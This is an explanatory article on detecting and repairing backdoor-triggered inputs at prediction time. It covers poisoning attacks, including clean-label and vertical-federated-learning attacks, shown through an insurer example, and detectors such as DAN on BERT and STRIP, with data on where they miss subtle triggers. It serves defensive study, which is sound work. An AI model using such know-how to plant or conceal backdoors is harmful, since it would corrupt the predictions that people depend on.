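# Detecting and repairing backdoor-triggered inputs at prediction time

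## Backdoors and the defences available at prediction time

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, that answer is called the target class. Most research on backdoors concerns images. The trigger in an image may be a visible sticker, a faint change to the pixels or a natural attribute such as a pair of glasses, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because a successful attack leaves accuracy on clean validation data intact, as Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MM-BD*.

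Defenders can act before, during or after training, or when the model is in use. Prediction-time defences act at this last stage. They leave the trained model unchanged and check each incoming query for signs of a trigger. The more ambitious ones also remove the trigger so that the model can still answer correctly.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such an attack might work outside image recognition. An insurance company wants to predict how risky an applicant is. A maker of wearable devices has data on the applicant's activity, and a clinic has medical records, but privacy law stops both from handing over raw data. Each therefore runs its data through its own neural network and sends the insurer only the resulting list of numbers. A dishonest wearable maker could plant a backdoor while the three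 train the system together, and later slip the trigger into the numbers it sends for an applicant. If the target class is "low risk", the insurer then approves someone it would otherwise have turned down.

The list of numbers is an embedding, the vector by which a network, or part of one, represents an input. An activation is the value of one internal unit of a network on a given input. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) treats "activation", "embedding", "feature" and "representation" as synonyms. The distinction matters because some defences replace a whole embedding while others limit single activations. Humans can't read either, so an underwriter looking at the wearable maker's embedding couldn't tell whether it described a keen runner or carried a trigger.

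The insurer's arrangement is vertical federated learning, in which several organisations, the participants, hold different features of the same people and train one model without pooling their data. Participant $i$ feeds its features $x_i$ into its own bottom model $B_i$ and sends the embedding $h_i = B_i(x_i)$ to the insurer's server. The server joins the embeddings end to end and passes them to a top model $T$, which makes the prediction $\hat{y} = T(h_1, \ldots, h_N)$. During training, the server compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label, which only the server holds, and updates the top model. It then sends each participant a gradient, which describes how changes to that participant's embedding would alter the error, and the participant uses it to update its bottom model. At prediction time, every participant must again send an embedding, but the models are not updated. The wearable maker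 therefore controls the same part of the top model's input on every query.

### How the backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training data. In the classical version, the attacker takes examples from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. For the insurer's model, this would mean taking records of high-risk people, adding the pattern and marking the records "low risk". Nothing else in those records indicates low risk, so the model learns to rely on the pattern.

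The wearable maker can't do this, because the labels are on the insurer's server. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence for vertical federated learning, concludes that an attacker in this setting can only poison examples with correct labels. The attacker adds the trigger to the embeddings of people who really are low-risk, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the low-risk label. Every label is true, so an audit of the labels would find nothing wrong. But the genuine features already predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on the trigger. One published attack, BadVFL, avoids this problem by replacing the low-risk person's local data with somebody else's before adding the trigger. The attacker's part of the record then contains little besides the trigger that could predict the label.

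This still requires the wearable maker to know who the low-risk people are. Published attacks typically start from a few labelled examples and infer the remaining labels from the gradients or embeddings. Zhao and colleagues think this assumes the attacker knows far too much. The insurer does not have to tell the wearable maker what the classes mean, or even how many there are, and they argue that none of the existing attacks is feasible if the insurer keeps this secret. That seems a fair criticism of the attacks as specified. It is a weaker reason to think the insurer is safe, since a company that supplies data to an insurer can probably guess roughly what the insurer wants to predict.

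### What the defender has to work with

Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor often can't train a replacement on clean data. Wang and colleagues describe two common cases. A user may have downloaded a classifier whose owner never published the training set, or an operator may run a legacy system whose training data nobody can find. They also assume that no clean classifier exists for the same task, since the defender could otherwise use it.

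The insurer trained the top model itself but never saw the features behind the embeddings, so it can't inspect or correct the wearable maker's records. It also can't simply drop the wearable maker, because the top model needs an embedding from every participant. Zhao and colleagues note that excluding one typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch. The insurer may not want to do that because of a suspicion alone.

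The defences available at prediction time depend on the operator's access to the model and to clean data. Someone with the model's weights can run a query through the network and read the activations at every layer. A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only its outputs and has to clean the query before sending it. *BDFirewall* (2025) presents a defence for such hosted models. Many methods also need some clean data. Wang and colleagues regard access to a small, independent clean set with examples from every class as the standard assumption in research on defending already trained models, but note that clean examples can be rare or expensive.

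The insurer does have the embeddings that participants sent during training. Cho and colleagues store those from the final pass over the training data and use them to learn what normal embeddings look like. Some may contain the trigger, since the attacker was already active by then. Zhao and colleagues object that every defence designed for vertical federated learning relies, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings that a real server would not have. As stated, the objection looks too strong for *VFLIP*, which deliberately learns from the poisoned set. But the method does need the attacker to have kept the trigger on target-class people during training, which the insurer cannot guarantee.

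### Four ways to respond

A defender who receives a query that may contain a trigger can reject the query, repair the input, repair the model's internal representation of it, or change the model.

Rejecting suspicious inputs is the simplest defence. STRIP, which Wu and colleagues describe in their survey, overlays the query with various other images and measures how much the predictions vary. Predictions for an ordinary image scatter under the overlays, but an image with a trigger tends to keep producing the same answer because the trigger still dominates, so the defender rejects it. A rejected input gets no prediction, which is a real problem for the insurer because a hostile wearable maker could hold up any application it liked by sending a strange embedding.

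Repairing the input means altering the query before the model processes it. The same survey covers ZIP, which applies a linear transformation to an image to destroy the trigger, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restore the damaged content. This suits someone who receives whole images, but the insurer receives no raw inputs, so it has none to repair.

It can, however, repair the representation. *VFLIP* discards the embeddings it flags as malicious and rebuilds the full set from the rest using a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of its input from the visible parts. Purification is the general term for repairing either an input or its representation.

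The remaining option is to change the model, by fine-tuning it on clean data or pruning the units that respond to the trigger. That is a separate line of research, as prediction-time defences leave the weights unchanged. Some methods are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cap each unit's activation, choosing the caps so that accuracy on clean samples stays high. They class this as mitigating the backdoor in a trained model, but it changes no trained weights and takes effect only when the model processes a query.

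### How to tell whether a defence worked

Three numbers measure how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly with the defence running. The defence must be running because a repair can make the model misclassify a clean input. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that receive the target class. Recovery rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label after the defence has acted. If $P$ is the repair and $f$ the backdoored model, clean accuracy and recovery rate both measure how often $f(P(x))$ equals the true label, on untriggered and triggered inputs respectively.

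To illustrate the differences, suppose the insurer tests its system on 300 clean applications, 100 from each risk class, and on 100 triggered applications from people who are actually high-risk.

| System | Clean applications correct (of 300) | Triggered: "low" (target) | Triggered: "medium" | Triggered: "high" (true) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
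| No defence | 270 | 96 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 96% | 3% |
| Defence A | 261 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 87% | 5% | 85% |
| Defence B | 261 | 5 | 70 | 25 | 87% | 5% | 25% |
| Always answers "medium" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Defences A and B have the same clean accuracy and the same attack success rate, but A gives the right answer for 85 of the 100 triggered applicants and B for only 25. Reporting only the first two metrics, as Cho and colleagues do for *VFLIP*, would hide this difference.

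The bottom row shows the extreme case, a model that predicts "medium" for every input. It never assigns a triggered applicant the target class, so its attack success rate is a perfect zero, but it is wrong about every one of those applicants. Its low clean accuracy of 33% reveals the problem here. A defence that predicts "medium" only for suspicious queries would be harder to catch. If it spots triggers well, its clean accuracy stays near 90% and its attack success rate near zero, and only the recovery rate shows that it still gets no triggered applicant right.

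*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, calls the recovery rate robust accuracy. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate can add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that received some other wrong label. With only two classes there is no other wrong label, so a defence that always returns a label and blocks the attack also recovers the correct label. Across four image datasets with between 10 and 200 classes, *BackdoorBench* found that the remainder grew with the number of classes.

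Papers calculate their results differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. An early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), defined attack success over all triggered inputs and accepted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. *BITE* (2022), on attacks against text classifiers, excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since the model should give them that label anyway. Zhao and colleagues include them and average over all classes equally. By their formula, a flawless defence in a three-class task would still show an attack success rate of 33%, because every target-class input correctly gets the target label. For accuracy and recovery they use macro-F1, an average of per-class scores that stops a common class from dominating the result. This is sensible for unbalanced data, but the scores can't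 be compared directly with plain percentages from other papers.

### Two assumptions behind every repair

Repairing a query at prediction time depends on the trigger leaving an irregularity that a defence can use. Many defences turn this into an anomaly score, which measures how far an input or its representation departs from what clean data would predict. In the insurer's case, the irregularity could plausibly be a mismatch between the two suppliers' embeddings. During training, the trigger appeared only alongside clinic embeddings of low-risk people, so when the wearable maker uses it on a high-risk applicant, the clinic embedding doesn't fit. However, the mismatch doesn't show which supplier is the attacker. Cho and colleagues decide this by majority vote among the participants, so they have to assume that fewer than half are attackers. Methods that repair a query without scoring it first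 also need an irregularity, since the trigger has to differ enough from the real content for the repair to destroy the trigger and preserve the content.

The other assumption is that enough clean information remains to answer correctly. Suppose the insurer identifies the bad embedding and discards it. If the clinic's records show a heart condition, the top model may still be able to predict "high risk". But if the danger showed up only in the activity data, the attacker has overwritten that evidence, and a rebuilt embedding can only reflect what is typical of people with similar clinic records.

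## Measuring how anomalous an embedding is

A defence that repairs only suspect queries computes an anomaly score for each query and flags the query if the score passes a threshold. Some scores measure how far the query's representation lies from those of clean data. Others measure the error in predicting one part of the representation from another. STRIP, the overlay test for images, measures how the model's output, rather than its representation, changes when the defender disturbs the input. Other scores count units with unusual activations or compute an "energy" from the model's raw outputs.

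### Distance from clean data

The simplest score is the straight-line distance between a query's embedding and the average clean embedding, but it ignores how the embedding's coordinates normally vary together. Suppose the wearable maker and the clinic each send the insurer a single number, where higher means healthier. The numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because active people tend to have good medical records. Applicants at (2, 2) and (2, −2) get the same score, but the first is just very healthy, while the second combines a runner's activity with a sick person's records, which almost never happens.

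The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. If clean embeddings have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together, then the squared distance of an embedding $h$ is

$$M(h)^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

This gives 4.2 for the first applicant and 80 for the second.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, use this distance to protect text classifiers. Their main experiments are on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. At each layer $i$ they take the vector $f_i(x)$ of a special token that BERT uses to summarise the text. From clean examples they estimate a mean $c_i^j$ for each class $j$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ for all classes, and then measure the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

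$$M_i(x) = \min_j \, (f_i(x)-c_i^j)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (f_i(x)-c_i^j).$$

Taking the nearest class matters because a negative film review isn't suspicious just for being unlike the positive ones.

Which layer exposes the trigger depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Against RIPPLES, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, layer 6 reached 0.99 and layer 12 only 0.52. Against another attack, layer 1 was already perfect and layer 12 was among the worst. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so their score, DAN, uses every layer. Distances at different layers have different scales, so DAN subtracts the clean mean $m_i$ of each layer's distances, divides by their standard deviation $s_i$ and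 keeps the largest result:

$$S_{\text{DAN}}(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x)-m_i}{s_i}.$$

They use 80% of the clean examples to estimate the class means and covariances, and the other 20% to compute $m_i$ and $s_i$. Without this split, the clean distances would look too small, because an estimate fits the examples it came from better than new ones.

On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, DAN missed 0.5% of triggered inputs on average over six attacks while flagging 6% of clean ones. Using only the last layer raised the miss rate to 70% on the four attacks tested that way. DAN did worse elsewhere, missing 30% of triggered inputs under one attack on a dataset of offensive tweets, and 45% when the trigger was a whole sentence and the model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT.

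### Predicting one part from another

In vertical federated learning, the server can check whether the participants' embeddings fit together. Cho and colleagues hide every embedding except $h_j$ from their masked autoencoder, which then outputs a prediction $\hat{h}_{j \to i}$ of participant $i$'s embedding. The anomaly score is the size of the error:

$$s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat{h}_{j \to i} - h_i \rVert_2.$$

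When the wearable maker uses the trigger on a high-risk applicant, the autoencoder predicts an ordinary high-risk activity embedding from the clinic's records. The wearable maker's embedding doesn't match this prediction, so the error is large. With more participants, each embedding gets one score from every other participant, and these scores serve as votes on whether it is malicious.

For normally distributed data, prediction error is actually a component of the Mahalanobis distance. If $e$ is the error in predicting $h_1$ from $h_2$ and $\Sigma_{1|2}$ is the usual covariance of that error, then

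$$M(h_1,h_2)^2 = M(h_2)^2 + e^\top \Sigma_{1|2}^{-1}\, e.$$

For the applicant at (2, −2), the clinic's value of −2 predicts an activity value of −1.8, so the error is 3.8. The error's usual variance is 0.19, so it contributes $3.8^2/0.19 = 76$ to the anomaly score. The clinic's value contributes the remaining 4, so nearly all of the score comes from the mismatch between the two values. An autoencoder can also learn relationships that a covariance matrix can't express, and it gives each participant a separate score. But it only works if the participants' data are related. If medical records were poor predictors of activity, the errors on clean applicants would be large too, and a trigger could go undetected.

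### Disturbing the input and watching the output

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate their test with a handwritten 8. When they blend it separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's predictions vary. They then add a small square that acts as a trigger for the target class 7 and repeat the blends, and the model predicts 7 every time.

The score uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives blended image $n$ a probability $y_{n,i}$ of belonging to class $i$, the average over $N$ blends is

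$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

STRIP treats low entropy as suspicious. Its formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions without comparing them with each other, so it doesn't quite measure how much the predictions vary, as is usually claimed. A model that put every blend in a different class with complete confidence would score zero, and so would one that always returned the target class with complete confidence. The test therefore depends on blending making the model unsure about clean images.

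With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered images in one of five combinations of dataset and trigger, and none in the other four. It needs only the model's outputs, so a customer of a hosted model can use it. However, it requires extra predictions, and ten blends added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. DAN needs access to the activations, but only from a single ordinary prediction.

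STRIP fails when the trigger doesn't dominate the blend. *MISA* (2021) shows that a trigger in the main part of an image can produce higher entropy than clean images do, whereas STRIP relies on triggered inputs having lower entropy. It also shows that the two distributions can overlap so much that no threshold separates them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP also appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes. On text, the test replaces random words, and a one-word trigger is as likely to be replaced as any other word. Chen and colleagues found that STRIP missed 77% of triggered inputs on SST-2.

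Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, compared STRIP with distance scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These are some of their AUROC results:

| Attack | STRIP | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blended (a faint image laid over the photograph) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
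| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| TaCT (works only on chosen classes) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Under the WaNet and TaCT attacks, triggered images tended to be closer to the clean average than clean images were by Euclidean distance, but farther from it by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for covariance. The advantage of Mahalanobis distance was smaller on a dataset of traffic signs, where its score reached only 0.71 against TaCT.

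### Choosing a threshold

The threshold controls the trade-off between the false positive rate, which is the share of clean queries that the defence flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of triggered queries that it doesn't flag. Defenders have clean examples but no triggered ones, so they can set the false positive rate but can't check that the miss rate is low.

Cho and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors on the training embeddings and set the threshold $\rho$ standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, $\rho = 3$ flags about 0.13% of clean embeddings. With other distributions, it can flag up to 10%.

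In STRIP, Gao and colleagues also assume a normal distribution, but flag inputs with low entropy. For one trigger on handwritten digits, clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. For a false positive rate of 0.05%, a normal distribution with these values puts the threshold below zero. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing.

A quantile threshold avoids the problem, whatever the shape of the distribution. The defender sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the clean scores exceeds it. Chen and colleagues allow 5% of clean validation examples to exceed the threshold.

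### A guarantee on false positives

A quantile from a limited sample is still only an estimate. If the clean examples happen to be unusually ordinary, the threshold will be too low and the defence will flag too many clean queries later. Xian and colleagues raise the threshold to allow for this. Let $\hat{F}(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ clean scores at or below $\lambda$, $\alpha$ the highest acceptable false positive rate and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. They choose $\lambda$ so that

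$$\hat{F}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample share of clean scores at or below a threshold is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share at every threshold. The true share at or below $\lambda$ is then at least $1 - \alpha + \varepsilon - \varepsilon = 1 - \alpha$, so at most a share $\alpha$ lies above $\lambda$.

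With the default of 1,000 clean examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin $\varepsilon$ is about 4.3 percentage points. A defender who wants at most 5% false positives therefore has to set the threshold where only 0.7% of the sample exceeds it. For targets below 4.3%, which the theorem doesn't cover, the method uses the highest clean score as its threshold. Covering a 1% target would take 18,445 clean examples.

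The problem is easier than that number makes it look. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ independent clean scores, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 1% is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So the fallback is much safer than it appears from the theorem, although such a high threshold may let more triggers through.

The guarantee holds for any model and any score, as long as the scores are independent and continuous and future clean queries come from the same distribution as the reference data. An insurer that set its threshold on last year's applicants would lose the guarantee if it entered a new country. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from a related task, scanning model weights for backdoors. It set its threshold using clean models trained with one recipe. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the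 learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold and were false positives.

Using the same examples to estimate the covariance and to set the threshold can also break the guarantee. A BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from 1,000 examples. Xian and colleagues stabilise the estimate $S$ by shrinking it towards a simpler matrix:

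$$\Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ the sum of the variances and $I$ the identity matrix. They choose $\beta$ so that a statistical test can't distinguish the scores of examples behind the estimate from those of held-out examples. That isn't proof that the scores have the same distribution, but in their image experiments the false positive rates did match the theoretical bounds.

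### The most powerful detection rule

A defence can keep false positives low without catching attacks, since scores drawn at random would satisfy the same guarantee. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the most triggered inputs at a given false positive rate flags an input when it is sufficiently more probable under the triggered distribution than under the clean one. Defenders can't apply this rule directly because they don't know the triggered distribution.

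Xian and colleagues work it out for a simple case. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and known covariance $\Sigma$. The model is a linear classifier that predicts the target class when $\theta^\top x > 0$. The trigger adds the same vector $\gamma$, of known length $c$, to every input. An attacker who wants the highest success rate must then choose $\gamma^* = c\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, which points in the direction of the classifier's weights. The defender can therefore read the trigger off the model, and the most powerful score is

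$$s(z) \propto \exp\!\left( z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - (z-\gamma^*)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\gamma^*) \right).$$

The exponent is the squared distance from the clean centre minus the squared distance from the triggered centre. Xian and colleagues treat this as a theoretical basis for the Mahalanobis score they use, which keeps only the first distance. Dropping the second distance changes what the score measures. The full exponent expands to $2\gamma^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ minus a constant, so the optimal score rises with displacement in one direction, whereas the Mahalanobis distance grows with displacement in any direction. An input displaced away from the trigger would get a high Mahalanobis score and a very low optimal one. The Mahalanobis score may well work in practice, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

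### Do distance scores miss subtle triggers?

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) criticises DAN for relying on distance alone. It also criticises NAS, a score that counts units whose activations leave their normal range, because averaging over units makes the score insensitive to subtle deviations.

Their own detector computes the Mahalanobis distance only at the three layers where clean classes separate best, and adds a second score for how the representation changes between layers. They subtract each layer's vector from the next and stack the differences in a matrix. Its singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \ldots$ measure how much of the change lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The score $s_1 / \sum_j s_j$ is high when one direction dominates, which they regard as a likely sign of a trigger. Across three datasets, four attacks and four language models, the combined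 detector missed 6% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 33% for NAS, 48% for DAN and 85% for STRIP.

This large improvement doesn't show that distance is the problem. Removing the second score changed AUROC by less than 1.5 percentage points in ten of the twelve cases they tested, so most of their detector's performance came from distance. The choice of layers doesn't fully explain the gap either. Against a sentence trigger in BERT, their detector still reached an AUROC of 0.998 when it used all layers, while DAN, which also uses all layers, got 0.58 in their tests.

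Their DAN results are also hard to reconcile with the original paper's. For sentence triggers on SST-2 with BERT, Hu and colleagues report that DAN missed 95.61% of triggered inputs, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 0.27%. The two teams may have set up the attack differently. But on a dataset of news articles, Hu and colleagues' version of DAN also flagged 41% of clean inputs, about eight times the usual target, which suggests poor calibration. One possible cause is that DAN, unlike Hu and colleagues' own detector, does not shrink its covariance estimate.

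Subtle triggers are still hard to detect. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, NAS missed 92% of triggered inputs to BERT, and Hu and colleagues' own detector missed 44%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 carry a trigger. Its detector catches 95% of triggered queries and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 95 triggered queries and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged queries carry a trigger.

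The detector is still informative, since a flagged query is about 94 times as likely as an average one to carry a trigger. But for half of the flagged queries to carry a trigger, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Tests of a few thousand inputs can't establish a rate that low. For two triggers on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that each of 2,000 clean images had higher entropy than any of 2,000 triggered images. But zero false alarms among 2,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, which would produce 1,500 false alarms in this example. The 5% target common in research on text would produce almost 50,000.

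### Repairing or rejecting a flagged query

If the service rejects everything it flags, it turns away 9,999 legitimate queries to stop 95 attacks. Repairing the flagged queries instead can fail far fewer legitimate users. If the model answers 85% of the flagged clean queries correctly after repair, about 8,500 legitimate users get the right answer and 1,500 get a wrong one.

Whether repair is better than rejection depends on the cost of mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of flagged queries that receive a wrong answer after repair, $C_w$ the average cost of a wrong answer and $C_r$ the cost of a rejection. Ignoring computing costs, repair is cheaper when $p\,C_w < C_r$. An app that sorts holiday photographs would easily meet this condition. But if the insurer can send rejected applications to an underwriter for \$50 each, and a wrong decision costs \$1,000 on average, repair is worthwhile only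 if fewer than 5% of the repaired answers are wrong, so 85% accuracy is far too low.

Flagged clean queries are also likely to be harder than average, because the detector flags unusual inputs. A repair that makes an applicant's embedding more typical could remove the signs of a rare illness that the insurer needed to know about.

The repair may also fail to stop the attack. Hu and colleagues tested BadActs, a defence that repairs activations, on SST-2 with BERT. Clean accuracy was between 71% and 82%, depending on the attack, and the attacks still succeeded 38% to 54% of the time. Such a failure can do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives and can use the trigger again.

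## Rebuilding a representation from the parts that remain

A defence that removes a suspect part of a representation has to replace it, because the model still needs a complete input. The defence can predict the missing part from the parts that remain, which is what a masked autoencoder learns to do.

### Learning to fill in a hidden part

He, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the method for photographs in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. They cut each photograph into 196 square patches and hide a random 75% of them, leaving 49 visible. An encoder network turns the visible patches into vectors. A decoder network receives those vectors and a placeholder at each hidden position, and outputs pixel values for the hidden patches. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels in the hidden patches only. The selection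 of hidden patches changes every time, so the networks learn to predict many parts of an image from many different sets of visible patches.

To repair a query, the defender hides the flagged part rather than a random one and uses the decoder's output as the replacement. Kaiming He and colleagues instead wanted a good encoder for image recognition, so they discard the decoder after training.

How much the network can fill in depends on how redundant the data are. Neighbouring patches often reveal what a missing patch looked like, which is why He and colleagues can hide 75% of an image. BERT, which learns from text in a similar way, typically hides only 15% of the words. When He and colleagues hid large blocks of an image instead of scattered patches, the errors grew and the rebuilt images became blurrier. Discarding the wearable maker's whole embedding is more like hiding a block, since the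 insurer has nothing else from that company.

### Why the prediction is an average

The blur is what one would expect from training on squared error. Let $X$ be a hidden number and $V$ the visible parts. If the network predicts $c$ whenever it sees $V = v$, its expected squared error is

$$E[(X-c)^2 \mid V=v] = \operatorname{Var}(X \mid V=v) + \left(E[X \mid V=v]-c\right)^2.$$

The network can't change the first term. The second is zero when $c = E[X \mid V=v]$, so the ideal prediction is the conditional mean. This is the average of $X$ over all cases with the same visible parts. The same holds for each number in an embedding.

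The autoencoder predicts an average, which can be unlike any of the cases behind it. Suppose half the people with a certain clinic record are keen runners with an activity value of 2, and the other half are sedentary with a value of −2. The autoencoder outputs 0, although nobody with that record has a value near 0, because this minimizes the expected squared error. Predicting 2 would be exactly right half the time, but its expected squared error would be 8 instead of 4. If the top model has learned that runners are low-risk and sedentary people are high-risk, it may well classify this applicant as medium-risk. That blocks an attack aimed at "low", but is wrong for everyone in the group.

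The ideal prediction depends on the loss. Cho and colleagues write their autoencoder's loss with the distance itself, not its square, which makes the ideal prediction a kind of median. If 70% of the group were runners, the median would be 2 and the mean 0.8. The median would describe a real kind of person, but it would be completely wrong about the other 30%.

### How redundancy limits detection and repair

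Suppose again that the wearable maker and the clinic each send one number, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the two numbers are normally distributed with correlation $r$. If the clinic sends $v$, the best prediction of the wearable maker's activity value is $rv$. The prediction error has variance $1-r^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This prediction, used as the rebuilt value, therefore captures a share $r^2$ of the variance in activity.

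If the trigger adds 1 to the clean activity value, the prediction error also shifts by 1. How noticeable that shift is depends on how large the error usually is.

| Correlation $r$ | Usual error (standard deviation) | Trigger shift in standard deviations | Triggered inputs caught at 5% false positives | Variance captured by the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 63% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 18% | 9% |

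When the correlation is high, the insurer catches most triggers of this size and can replace the activity value with one close to the truth. The insurer misses most of them when the correlation is low, and the replacement is barely better than a guess. An applicant with a clinic value of −2 would get a rebuilt activity value of −1.8 under the high correlation and −0.6 under the low one, which is much closer to the average applicant's value.

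A larger trigger is easier to detect but no easier to repair. At $r = 0.3$, a shift of 5 would stand out by 5.2 standard deviations, yet the rebuild would still capture only 9% of the variance. A good detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the model can still answer correctly.

More redundancy would also make the wearable maker's data less useful to the insurer. If $r$ were 1, the insurer could rebuild the activity value perfectly, but it would have no reason to buy that data.

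### Simpler repairs

A defender can also set the suspect part to zero, replace it with an average, clip it to a normal range or denoise the whole representation. Suppose an applicant's true values are both −2, but the wearable maker sends 4 instead of its −2. With $r = 0.9$, the repairs give these results.

| Repair | Activity value | Clinic value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Set to zero, or to the average | 0 | −2 |
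| Clip to within 2 standard deviations | 2 | −2 |
| Denoise the pair | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuild from the clinic's value | −1.8 | −2 |

The average activity value here is 0, so setting a value to zero also sets it to the average. If typical values were around 10, a zero would itself be extreme, and the top model's output might be unpredictable. Cho and colleagues avoid this by standardising the embeddings first, so that zero is always the average. Even then, the replacement uses none of the clinic's information about the applicant. Its expected squared error is 1, compared with 0.19 for the rebuild at $r = 0.9$ and 0.91 at $r = 0.3$, where the simpler method is only slightly worse.

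Clipping doesn't require the defender to flag anything, since most clean values already lie within the range. But the attacker can still use the most extreme value allowed, and clipping has no effect on a trigger that stays within the normal range.

Denoising moves the whole representation towards the region where clean data lie. At $r = 0.9$, clean pairs cluster around the line where the two values are equal, and the nearest point on that line to (4, −2) is (1, 1). Denoising works well when every value contains a little noise, but badly when one value is entirely false, because it also changes the correct value, here moving the clinic value from −2 to 1. *PurSAMERE* (2026), one of the more elaborate denoisers for images, moves an image towards a nearby peak in a smoothed version of the data's probability density. It is meant to counter adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool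 a model, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### CoPur: finding the few false embeddings

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes a repair that uses all the embeddings but assumes that only a few are false. In its setting, a group of sensors, such as those in a phone and a watch, send embeddings to a server for a joint prediction. An attacker who takes over some sensors can make them send anything, or nothing.

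The method needs a model of clean embeddings. Liu and colleagues assume that the participants' joined embedding lies on a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the embedding has numbers. They train an ordinary autoencoder, which receives the whole embedding but has to compress it through a narrow middle layer. In one of their experiments, ten participants send 32 numbers each, and the middle layer compresses these 320 numbers to 150. If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, a clean embedding $l$ should satisfy $D(E(l)) = l$.

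The server receives $h = l + e$, where $e$ is the corruption. Because the attacker controls few participants, most blocks of $e$ are zero, with one block for each participant. The ideal repair would be the clean embedding that disagrees with the fewest participants, but finding it is computationally intractable in general. CoPur instead solves

$$\min_l \sum_i \lVert h_i - l_i \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l,$$

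where the sum covers the participants that sent something. A real autoencoder never reproduces its input perfectly, so in practice the constraint allows a total error of up to $\delta$.

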